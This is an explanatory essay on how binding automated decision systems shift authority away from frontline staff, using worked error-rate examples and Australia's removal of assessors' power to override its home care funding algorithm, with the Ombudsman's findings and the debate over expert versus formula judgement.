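# Authority and control when organisations must defer to automated decision systems

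## What it means for a system's output to bind staff

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into a score, a ranking or a decision. Some systems apply fixed rules written by people, such as a points table for housing need, and others use a model trained on past cases. Organisations use both kinds to allocate scarce or costly things such as home care, disability funding, transplant organs, loans, shop stock and housing. Staff handling a case often treat the system's result as advice, but some organisations require them to obtain the system's approval before they grant anything, or to adopt its result as the decision.

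Rules of this sort move authority among the frontline staff who handle individual cases, their managers and the people who design the software. They also matter to the person whose care or money is at stake, who may want to know whom to persuade. The answer depends little on how sophisticated the software is, because a points table with no exceptions binds a caseworker as firmly as a neural network does.

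### One application under four rules

In an invented case, a woman of 83 applies for public funding for daily help at home. An assessor visits her, works through a set list of questions and enters the answers into software, which returns a refusal because her score is just below the threshold. The assessor thinks the woman qualifies because her daughter, who gets her up and dressed every morning, is moving abroad next month. The list has no question about that. The assessor is also a delegate, meaning the funding agency has given her the power to make and sign the decision.

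If the output is advisory, the assessor weighs the software's refusal against what she saw, grants the funding and signs. The software's result affects her decision only as far as she finds it persuasive.

Under a default with an override, the system's refusal becomes the decision unless the assessor replaces it. She can still overrule it, but she now has to act to do so. This makes little difference if the override takes two clicks, but if it takes a four-page justification and an awkward call with her manager, she may let a borderline refusal stand.

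Under an approval requirement, an application is granted only if both the assessor and the system approve it. The assessor can refuse an application the system has approved, but she cannot grant one it has not approved. She therefore has discretion (freedom to choose among outcomes) only when the system approves.

When a system's output is binding, the assessor must adopt the result whatever it is, as with the Australian home care assessment tool after its override was removed.

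The same assessor signs the letter under all four rules, and a refusal letter might be worded identically under each. But under the approval requirement and the binding output, nobody who has met the applicant can turn the refusal into a grant. Short of an appeal, only the people who set the threshold, chose the questions or made the rule can do that, and they would normally do it through a change that applies to every applicant. Because the assessor enters the answers, she could still influence the result, but only by misreporting, such as by recording the woman as frailer than she found her.

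### Keeping the signature and losing the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior holds the right to decide and a subordinate proposes a project. Each can spend effort on finding out what the possible projects are worth; the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposed. An uninformed superior approves the proposal, because that is better for her than choosing blindly, provided their interests overlap at least a little. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, the chance that he is informed and she is not. If she is informed in one case in five and he always is,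 he controls the outcome in four cases in five without any formal authority.

Anything that lowers *E* shifts real authority without a change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole point to overload, which leaves a superior less attention for each matter, and to urgency, which makes it harmful to wait for her own findings. Software can take the subordinate's place, and Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether a person or an AI should hold the right to decide. A busy assessor with an advisory score on her screen is in much the same position as the overloaded superior.

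The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found something similar in recruitment. Most employers it dealt with thought their scoring tools only supported decisions. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager trained to review every candidate's score, which the tool colours red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager submitted them and had the authority not to.

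*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can also gain real authority earlier in the process, by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off.

Aghion and Tirole's model also includes a case similar to the overridable default. A subordinate may act without prior approval, and his superior can stop him afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. She intervenes only when the loss she would prevent is larger. By the same reasoning, an organisation that makes overrides steadily more laborious can make a default almost binding without abolishing the override.

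An approval requirement binds staff differently. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can always reverse her subordinate once she knows better. The assessor in the care example does know better, but she cannot grant the funding because she has lost the formal right to approve it. Her signature on the refusal records what other people decided in advance. More time per case would help the hiring manager decide properly, but it would not let the assessor grant the funding.

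Some regulators now consider whether the person who signs a decision has the power to change it. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), bases its test on whether a person has the discretion and authority to alter the decision before it takes effect. Entering the data or designing the system does not count. California applies a similar test. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, human involvement there requires a reviewer with authority to make or change the decision. An assessor who signs a refusal she has no power to alter would seem to fail both tests.

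The ICO leaves out software that only applies a simple rule a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, because it considers the decision to be that person's. That may be sensible for data protection law, but the shop assistant still cannot accept a card that the software rejects.

Whoever signs a decision tends to remain responsible for it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, warn that when staff lack adequate support, their practical influence over decisions may decline while they remain responsible for them. They argue that a person's responsibility can never exceed their scope to decide. If they are right, an employer cannot fairly blame the assessor for a refusal she was bound to issue.

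### Why an approval requirement is more than strong advice

An approval requirement differs from advice, even advice that carries great weight, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply for care funding and 600 of them are eligible. Staff and the system each misjudge 10% of the eligible applicants and 10% of the ineligible ones. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by staff on a case makes a mistake by the system on the same case neither more nor less likely.

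When staff decide alone, they wrongly refuse 60 of the 600 eligible people and wrongly fund 40 of the 400 ineligible ones. If staff and system must both approve, an eligible person gets funding only when both are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So 486 eligible people get funding and 114 do not. An ineligible person gets funding only when both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 4 people out of 400.

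Wrongful refusals have nearly doubled, even though nobody's judgement has become worse. The rule turns every disagreement between staff and system into a refusal. They disagree on 180 of the 1,000 applications, and 108 of those come from eligible people.

The reasoning goes back to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), which compares two ways for a pair of fallible managers to approve projects. It calls the arrangement a hierarchy if a project needs both managers' approval, and a polyarchy if either manager's approval is enough. If one manager approves a good project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*); the same formulas hold for bad projects, with a lower *p*. Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. The table applies this to the care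 example and some variations.

| Rule for granting funding | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people funded | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, or the system alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 114 | 4 | 118 |
| Both must approve, half of each one's errors shared | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Both must approve, all errors shared | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Either may approve, independent errors | 6 | 76 | 82 |

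With the approval requirement, the agency refuses 54 more eligible people than staff would alone and makes 36 fewer wrongful grants. The requirement is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful grant does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. An agency with a fixed budget might believe that it does, since money that goes to an ineligible person can leave an eligible one without. Sah and Stiglitz show that a second review is worth more as the share of bad projects rises, so the case for the requirement would be stronger if most applicants were ineligible.

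The binding output and staff alone share the first row of the table, with equal totals, but they don't harm the same people. Staff would have funded 54 of the 60 eligible people whom the system wrongly refuses.

Staff who always deferred to an advisory refusal would produce the same 114, so this result does not yet show how a veto differs from very persuasive advice. The difference appears when staff get better. If training were so good that staff never erred, wrongful refusals would fall to zero with advisory output, since staff could disregard the system whenever it was wrong. With an approval requirement, 60 eligible people would still go without, because staff cannot correct the system's wrongful refusals, however skilled they are or however much evidence they have.

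Some of the people on that floor, such as the woman whose daughter is leaving, are "broken leg" cases, in which a person correctly spots that the algorithm is wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) take the term from the psychologist Paul Meehl in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, which also works out when a combination of person and system does better than either alone. Provided that the combined decision follows the two whenever they agree, it must meet two conditions. The system must be wrong more often than right in the cases where the decision sides with the person against it, and the person must be wrong more often than right in the cases where the decision sides with the system. The approval requirement in the example fails both conditions, because it sides with whichever of the two refuses and 60% of the disputed applicants are eligible, so errors rise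 from 100 to 118.

A right to override does not automatically satisfy those conditions either. Staff and system are equally accurate here, so an assessor would gain nothing by overriding at random. She has to be able to tell which refusals are mistaken.

### When staff and system make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail in the example is that staff and system err independently. If *q* is the share of applicants whom both misjudge, the approval requirement produces 600 × (0.2 − *q*) wrongful refusals and 400 × *q* wrongful grants. Independent errors give *q* = 0.01. If half of each one's errors are shared, *q* is 0.05, which gives 90 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful grants. If all are shared, the second approval changes nothing. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove more generally that unanimous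 approval gives less protection against bad proposals as correlation rises, and that near-perfect correlation makes a committee of fixed size behave like a single judge.

There are good reasons to expect some overlap. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, note that separate decision makers often rely on similar information and that early opinions sway later ones. Both apply to home care. If the assessor mishears an answer, the mistake affects both her judgement and the score. If she sees the refusal before she has decided, she may stop looking for reasons to disagree.

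How well reviewers catch a system's errors can also depend on that system's settings. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) reports that reviewers became progressively worse at catching a system's false matches as its settings became stricter. Presumably the false matches that get past a strict setting are the closest lookalikes, which would fool people too.

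Staff and system errors may overlap to different degrees for eligible and ineligible applicants, as Li and Hai's model allows. Suppose forged medical letters account for all 40 wrongful grants and deceive both staff and the system, while errors about eligible people remain independent. The approval requirement then denies care to 114 eligible people, 54 more than would otherwise be refused, and prevents none of the 40 wrongful grants.

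Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when a person's errors and an AI's are negatively correlated, a decision maker who is free to use both can guarantee an improvement. Under a veto, however, negative correlation harms eligible applicants. If staff and system never err on the same case, *q* is zero and there are no wrongful grants, but 120 eligible people go without funding, more than under any other pattern of errors.

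### Three views of whether to bind staff

Supporters of binding staff to a system's output argue that a good system judges more accurately and consistently than the people who depart from it, so most overrides make decisions worse. Others would give staff the final say, arguing that every system misses facts that someone close to the case can see, and that the affected person is owed a decision by someone able to act on those facts. A third group considers the debate over overrides misplaced, because the designers and managers who choose the questions, thresholds and workloads hold the real authority whether or not staff can override the system.

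## Australia's home care algorithm and the removal of the override

Australians have argued over all three views since November 2025, when the federal health department made the output of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) binding. The IAT is a digital questionnaire that assessors complete with older people who apply for government-funded care. An algorithm turns the answers into a level of funding for help at home. The department's guidance in May 2025 let assessors change that level, but the department prohibited this on 1 November 2025, when a new programme called Support at Home began.

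### From interview to funding level

The assessor interviews the applicant in person or, in about 24% of assessments, by phone. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told a Senate committee on 1 April 2026 that the interview could take up to three hours when someone's needs were complex (testimony reported in The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*; date from Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*).

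Assessors enter the answers in an online portal or an app, or write them on a paper form and type them in later, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). The questions cover everyday tasks such as walking, bathing, cooking and managing money. They also cover complications such as poor eyesight and incontinence, and whether a carer is available, so the IAT might catch some of what the invented questionnaire in the first section missed. The tool includes eleven established clinical tests, such as tests of memory and mobility, but assessors use many of them only when the applicant meets set criteria. Assessors can also add free-text notes, which the algorithm doesn't use but which help the assessor write a support plan afterwards.

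The department's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2025) describes an algorithm with three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how far existing help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. In papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, an official describes the third layer as regression equations. These add up factors, each multiplied by a weight that statisticians have estimated from past cases.

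The algorithm classifies a person as ineligible for ongoing help at home, eligible for entry-level help from the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or eligible for one of eight Support at Home levels. Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106. An error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

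A separate algorithm gives people approved for Support at Home a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. For some applicants, the category matters more than the funding level. John Wilson, who was almost 92, faced a ten-month wait. His daughter wrote to the aged care minister, Sam Rae, that this was quite possibly a lifetime for him. He died in late April 2026, and his funding came through three weeks later, SBS News reported.

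On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Priority categories only determine the order of that queue, so with the same budget, moving Wilson forward would have moved someone else back.

### What the delegate decides

The assessor makes a recommendation, and an assessment delegate makes the decision. Delegates exercise the powers of the System Governor, the office that oversees access to care under the Aged Care Act 2024. An email of 14 October 2025 among the department's released papers describes two of the decisions they make. A delegate approves a person's access to funded services under section 65 of the Act and decides the person's classification level under section 78. The classification decision must follow the criteria, methods or procedures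 in the Aged Care Rules 2025. Section 81-10 of those rules lists the criteria for each level.

Only clinical delegates may approve a Support at Home level. Non-clinical delegates can approve only entry-level help, equipment and home modifications, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026). But clinical delegates cannot choose the level they approve. At the April hearing David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the point of such a decision-maker was. Atkinson replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure that assessors had filled in the tool as their training required. In Atkinson's account, the delegate's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person, so a delegate can still object to an answer.

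The legal basis for the ban on overrides is less obvious than the department's guidance suggests. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, found no mention of overrides in section 81-10. He told the Senate that the prohibition was on page 37 of a user guide (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). Even so, delegates may lack the power to override, because they have only the powers that the law gives them. If the rules place a person at level 5, a delegate who awards level 6 is not following them, whether or not they mention overrides. The Ombudsman later read the law in much the same way.

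Scarr's point applies more strongly to the algorithm's third layer. On 19 October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that the rules spelled out the first two layers but not the regression equations. Scarr sat on the Senate committee that scrutinised the rules, and the committee could not have examined the equations from the rules. A delegate calculating someone's level by hand from section 81-10 could not have finished either.

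### How the permission disappeared

Assessors had reason to expect an override. In 2022 the department tested an early version of the IAT in a "living lab" overseen by Flinders University, where assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Atkinson told senators that the override was available in that trial. HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) reports that the department's May 2025 guide for assessors also let them accept or adjust the tool's result and add their own recommendations. This permission was on page 51, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. The manual that replaced the guide prohibits overrides in section 5.7.7.

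The November change affected the instructions more than the software. Assessors could still use the override button to move someone from level 5 to level 6. Officials acknowledged this in the department's manual, but told assessors that they "must not" do it and told delegates not to approve any such recommendation.

The department stopped assessors from using the override to correct someone's ongoing level of home care, but kept it for directing people to other kinds of care. Assessors still have to override the result, for instance, to recommend a nursing home place or a respite stay without ongoing help at home, or to put someone on the end-of-life pathway. They select a reason and write an explanation.

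In questions and answers prepared for the launch, officials said they would enforce the new instruction by monitoring overrides regularly and taking up any misuse with the assessment organisations through contract management. They would be "supportive and educational" at first. The department has considerable leverage over these organisations. It awarded them $1.5 billion in five-year contracts in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. In the same questions and answers, officials ruled out an exception for First Nations applicants and pointed assessors to culturally appropriate tests within the tool instead.

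The department has said that it met assessment organisations before 1 November to explain the change. Providers and assessors told The Medical Republic's sister publication that they had only a few days' notice. The released papers support the complaint about timing. They include talking points for telephone calls to every assessment organisation "on the eve" of the new Act, in which officials were to mention that the updated manual would come out that day.

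### Who decided, and when

Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, told the April hearing that the decision to remove the override was "made by government". He said the decision to use an algorithm came out of the normal deliberations on the 2024–25 budget, and The Medical Republic dates the removal of the override to the same period. Neither official named a person responsible for the decision.

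The government delivered that budget in May 2024. If ministers had ruled out overrides by then, the department contradicted that decision for part of the following year by telling assessors that overrides were allowed. The manual gives the title of the May 2025 guide as the *Aged Care Act 2024 Guide for the Single Assessment System*, so the guide was not simply left over from the old law.

The internal emails suggest that officials were still working out the consequences two weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025, two of them settled a list of points on the override for Pugh. On 19 and 20 October, officials exchanged comments on example scenarios, some from the team that reviews decisions. By the end of the month, the talking points described the new position as based on "clear legal guidance". The department has withheld several pages of the papers as legally privileged, so outsiders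 cannot judge how clear the guidance was.

The government most likely chose a fixed formula in 2024, and the department understood only late what this meant for assessors. However, a late change of mind would have produced much the same evidence. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says released emails show the department warning Rae three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override. A campaign page is weak evidence, though the date is consistent with the other evidence.

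According to HelloCare (2026), Rae said in March 2026 that any suggestion that the override had been removed rested on a "misunderstanding", because assessors still did the clinical work and the automated part only applied the rules equally to everyone. The minister's account is hard to reconcile with the department's preparations. One of the questions that officials expected in October began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and their answer did not dispute it.

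### The department's case for a fixed result

Pugh told senators that the old system had given people with similar clinical needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Under the previous programme, Home Care Packages, assessors placed people on one of four levels. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of the packages they approved were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Pugh said that some people got more than they needed and that recipients had accumulated $4 billion in unspent funds.

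The gap between 20% and 60% is so large that health is unlikely to explain all of it, though some of it could arise because one region's applicants may be older or frailer than another's. The unspent money is weaker evidence. When a member of parliament complained in November 2026 that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, HeadTopics reported that Rae blamed providers' lack of capacity. The same shortage could have left Home Care recipients with money that they needed but could not use.

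Cost is also part of the argument. The department has said that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and equitably. The National Aged Care Alliance, a coalition of 43 organisations in the sector, argued in a paper before the launch that much of the new design served to control government spending. The two descriptions are compatible. A fixed formula lets the government predict the total bill from applicants' answers, but if assessors can move people up a level, the bill also depends on thousands of individual judgements.

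The department cites trial data as evidence that the formula works. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial* (2023) reports that a national live trial collected 22,002 assessments from April to July 2023. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm.

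The 2023 data give little support for removing the override. The department had hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the data, and the released papers include its findings. Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It did not examine the modelling, and it wrote that whether the system could perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside its scope. It advised that a system meant for funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's money.

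Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Fewer than 3% of assessments, or about 660 people, included the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because few participants met the criteria. A formula may be less reliable for conditions that seldom appear in its data, and several later complaints concerned dementia and other complex illnesses.

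How the designers settled on the right answer for each case matters as much as the number of cases. They had experts estimate from completed assessments how much support each person would need. The Hindustan Times article explains that, ideally, they would have checked which services led to good outcomes for people with different needs, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. The algorithm therefore reproduces the typical judgement of experts who worked from forms, and an assessor who has met the applicant must follow it. This may well be more consistent than letting each assessor decide the level of support, but whether it is more accurate depends on how much the assessor sees that the form leaves out.

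### Wrong answers or wrong results

Assessors soon reported results they could not defend. HelloCare describes a woman with vascular dementia and other illnesses who needed care around the clock, but whom the tool classed as having no impairment. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

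Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who now receives home care, served on the working group that helped design the IAT. She told reporters that the group had intended the tool to take in assessors' notes and adjustments (HelloCare, 2026). In an interview that Scarr read to the Senate, she said that "the worst thing the government did" was to stop assessors overriding the tool.

The department answered that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" in the tool first, and Pugh told senators that the IAT was only as strong as the information entered into it. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* interpreted this as blaming assessors for wrong results, which goes further than what the department said. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the output could be entirely wrong even if the input was right.

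A second look at the answers will help if an assessor has missed a symptom. But the equations can also give a correctly recorded symptom too little weight. That error needs a different remedy, because every careful assessor will get the same wrong level.

The department's answer is also hard to reconcile with its case for consistency. If results depend heavily on how well each assessor fills in the form, two assessors can still get different levels for the same person. Assessors' judgement then affects the funding through the answers they record, which is harder to notice than an override with a written reason.

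Comparing the tool's results with independent clinical judgements would show which kind of error is more common. At Senate hearings in June 2026, Pocock told officials that the department had never given clinicians a batch of results to assess independently. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that an outside organisation had reviewed the data behind the algorithm but no professional had audited its results. According to HelloCare (2026), the department's secretary confirmed around the same time that nobody had trialled the final version of the algorithm before the launch.

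Supporters and critics have both turned to appeals instead. An applicant has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a classification. In March 2026 the government's defenders could point to 800 complaints out of 180,000 assessments, less than half a per cent. At the April hearing Pugh said the department had finalised 181 of about 800 requests for review and had changed the decision in 24 of those 181 (13%).

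Later figures look worse for the tool. The Aged Care Guide reported that 92 decisions were affirmed, 132 were varied or set aside, 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. If the April total also included withdrawn and invalid requests, the share of requests that led to a changed decision rose from 13% to 24%. Among requests that ended in a ruling, the later share was 59%.

None of these percentages measures how often the tool is wrong. People who ask for a review probably have stronger grounds than most, so 59% would overstate the error rate. Half of one per cent would understate it, because some applicants do not know how the tool reached their level and some are too ill or tired to appeal. A decision might also change because an answer was corrected, not because the algorithm was at fault.

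### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight. Anderson published a 104-page report on 26 October.

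Anderson concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they consider a result clinically inappropriate. This applies to both the priority category and the funding level. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint to him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs.

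Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson's harshest criticism, that officials had failed to understand important parts of the law they had drafted and might still not understand them. This fits the department's guidance in 2025, when it allowed overrides in May and discovered in October that the law ruled them out.

Anderson also found that official information gave the impression that the government's trials and consultations concerned the present tool, when they had concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he found no meaningful consultation on the current model. He also found that the department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required. This finding particularly weakens the department's defence, because a system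 that relies on accurate answers needs qualified people to record them.

The Ombudsman assessed the tool against two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme in which the government wrongly calculated people's debts, and found that the department had complied with neither. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should have a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that the public should be able to see the rules and algorithms. The second was that the government should have a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

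In the email of 19 October 2025, before the launch, the official who noted the missing regression equations wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Anderson said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. The official was describing the mathematics, which an expert could follow if given the equations, but nobody outside the department could check a result without them.

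The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the report appeared. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce results.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, though Anderson said that people had raised serious questions about the results and that many were inappropriate. His findings are strong evidence that the department required its staff to follow the algorithm without adequate testing, explanation or legal understanding. They do not show whether assessors with an override would, on average, have made better decisions than the algorithm.

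### Repairs short of an override

The first change came before the Ombudsman reported. Until the end of June 2026, assessors could not edit an assessment after finalising it, although a delegate could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. From 29 June, delegates could return an assessment for amendment before deciding, and could see both the original and revised results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called this a workaround that would save the department from admitting a problem.

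Asking the assessor to review the answers is a reasonable way to fix wrong answers, but it doesn't fix wrong weights. It could also bring back some discretion unofficially, because a delegate who thinks a level is too low can request a review and see whether the new answers raise it. If staff used reviews to change answers that weren't really mistakes, they would in effect be overriding the algorithm without recording the reason.

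Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, championed a bill to restore assessors' power to overrule the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it on 2 July with the support of the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock. The governing Labor Party opposed the bill, and the petition on Change.org accuses the government of blocking it in the House of Representatives.

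According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors step in when they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. An override that can only raise an assessment gives each applicant the more favourable of two judgements. As in the earlier worked example, it would reduce wrongful refusals but increase wrongful grants. Critics who regard underassessment as the main harm would accept that trade-off. With a fixed budget, though, the extra grants would leave less for people further down the waiting list.

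Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that, as the bill passed, Rae promised the government would introduce its own mechanism. The government announced the details on 16 October. From January 2027, it expects to let assessors refer doubtful results to the department for review in exceptional circumstances. Assessors would gain a way to object, but the department would have the power to change the result, rather than the delegate who signs the decision.

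Anderson doubted this would be enough. He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not accept it, and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases.

In November the Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override both algorithms. Its members also worried that the new arrangements for people with complex needs were not flexible enough at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. Labor senators reserved their view until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry by a year, to November 2027.

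The government has separately commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. In June, Rae conceded that he was "not satisfied" with the part of the tool that sets priority, and officials were still examining it in late November. Parliament has finished sitting for 2026, so the override bill cannot become law before 2027. Until the review route opens in January, an assessor who disagrees with a correctly calculated level can only explain it to the applicant and mention the right to ask for reconsideration.

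## The case for making staff follow the system

Australia's health department defended barring staff from changing its system's result mainly by arguing that people with similar needs should get similar help. Others who want to bind staff add that formulas produce better judgments than experts do, that generosity to one applicant leaves less for another, and that staff who can bend a rule come under pressure to bend it. American organ transplantation is a hard test of these claims. Its rules require staff to offer organs in an order set by a computer, but by 2024 staff were departing from that order for nearly one in five transplanted organs.

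### People who are not in the room

Applicants for home care don't choose their assessor, so equal treatment keeps the result from depending on which one they get. Someone waiting for a transplant has even more reason to care about equal treatment, because she never sees the decisions to pass her over. Wilkerson (2025) writes in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that patients on the list must trust that they have fair and equal access. He chairs an American working group on "allocation out of sequence", the official term for skipping people on the list.

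Discretion can also be unfair to people the assessor never meets. Suppose an agency with a fixed budget lets its staff make 50 upgrades in a year, each costing $10,000. Every upgrade may be deserved, but the $500,000 total would have paid for 25 more people at $20,000 each, who instead stay on the waiting list. Nobody weighed their needs against those of the 50, because each assessor compared her applicant only with the threshold. The people who set a formula's thresholds are better placed to make that comparison, since they decide for all applicants at once and know the budget. The trade-off is unavoidable with organs, because each kidney can go to only one patient.

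Discretion can be a burden to staff as well. If an assessor can move someone up a level, a desperate son has a reason to shout at her, her manager to pressure her, and a dishonest applicant to offer her money. If she can't, none of them gains anything by trying. This argument relies on the fact that a favour and a sound professional judgement can look the same in the file, not on most staff being corrupt. If the rules allow an override, an inspector who finds one has to work out why someone made it, whereas under a strict rule the override itself is a breach.

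### Formulas against expert judgement

Researchers have long studied the claim that formulas judge better than experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. An expert can combine the facts in her head, or a formula can combine them using fixed weights. In all of the about 20 studies Meehl found that compared the two methods, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

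*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies from many fields favoured the expert. Meehl was citing a meta-analysis that Grove and colleagues did not publish until 2000, and their own summary is less one-sided. Formulas did substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. A close result still favours the formula because it is cheaper and more consistent, but it isn't evidence that experts make things worse.

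Dawes, Faust and Meehl made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). One of their examples was distinguishing psychosis from neurosis with a personality questionnaire. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had devised a rule that added three of a patient's scores, subtracted two others and diagnosed psychosis if the total was 45 or more. In a test on 861 patients, the rule was right 70% of the time. Clinicians who read the same scores were right 62% of the time on average, and the best clinician was right 67% of the time.

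Part of the explanation is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while an expert's answer varies with tiredness, the cases she has seen lately and even the order in which she reads the file. Experts also seldom learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to correct the weight they give each fact.

The research supports dividing the work between experts and formulas more than it supports dispensing with experts. In some of the early studies, the formula's inputs were clinicians' own impressions of the patient. The clinicians observed well enough, but the formula was better at combining their observations. Australian officials described their home care tool similarly.

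The evidence applies less directly to that tool because Meehl's formulas predicted outcomes that researchers could later check, whereas the Australian algorithm imitates experts' estimates. Even so, Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula fitted to a clinician's own judgements usually predicted slightly better than the clinician, because it removed the inconsistency. But such a formula also copies any mistake that the experts share. In most of the studies, the expert also saw no more information than the formula used, so the results are a weaker guide to how an assessor who has met the applicant would perform.

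### Too many broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The injury justifies overruling the formula because anyone can verify it, it is nearly certain to affect the trip, and such injuries are too rare for the formula's designers to have had data on them.

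The invented applicant whose daughter is moving abroad meets the first two conditions fairly well. She may not meet the third, because carers often move away, fall ill or die. Someone who favours binding staff would say the designers should add a question about losing a carer, which would help every applicant in that position, not only those with an observant assessor.

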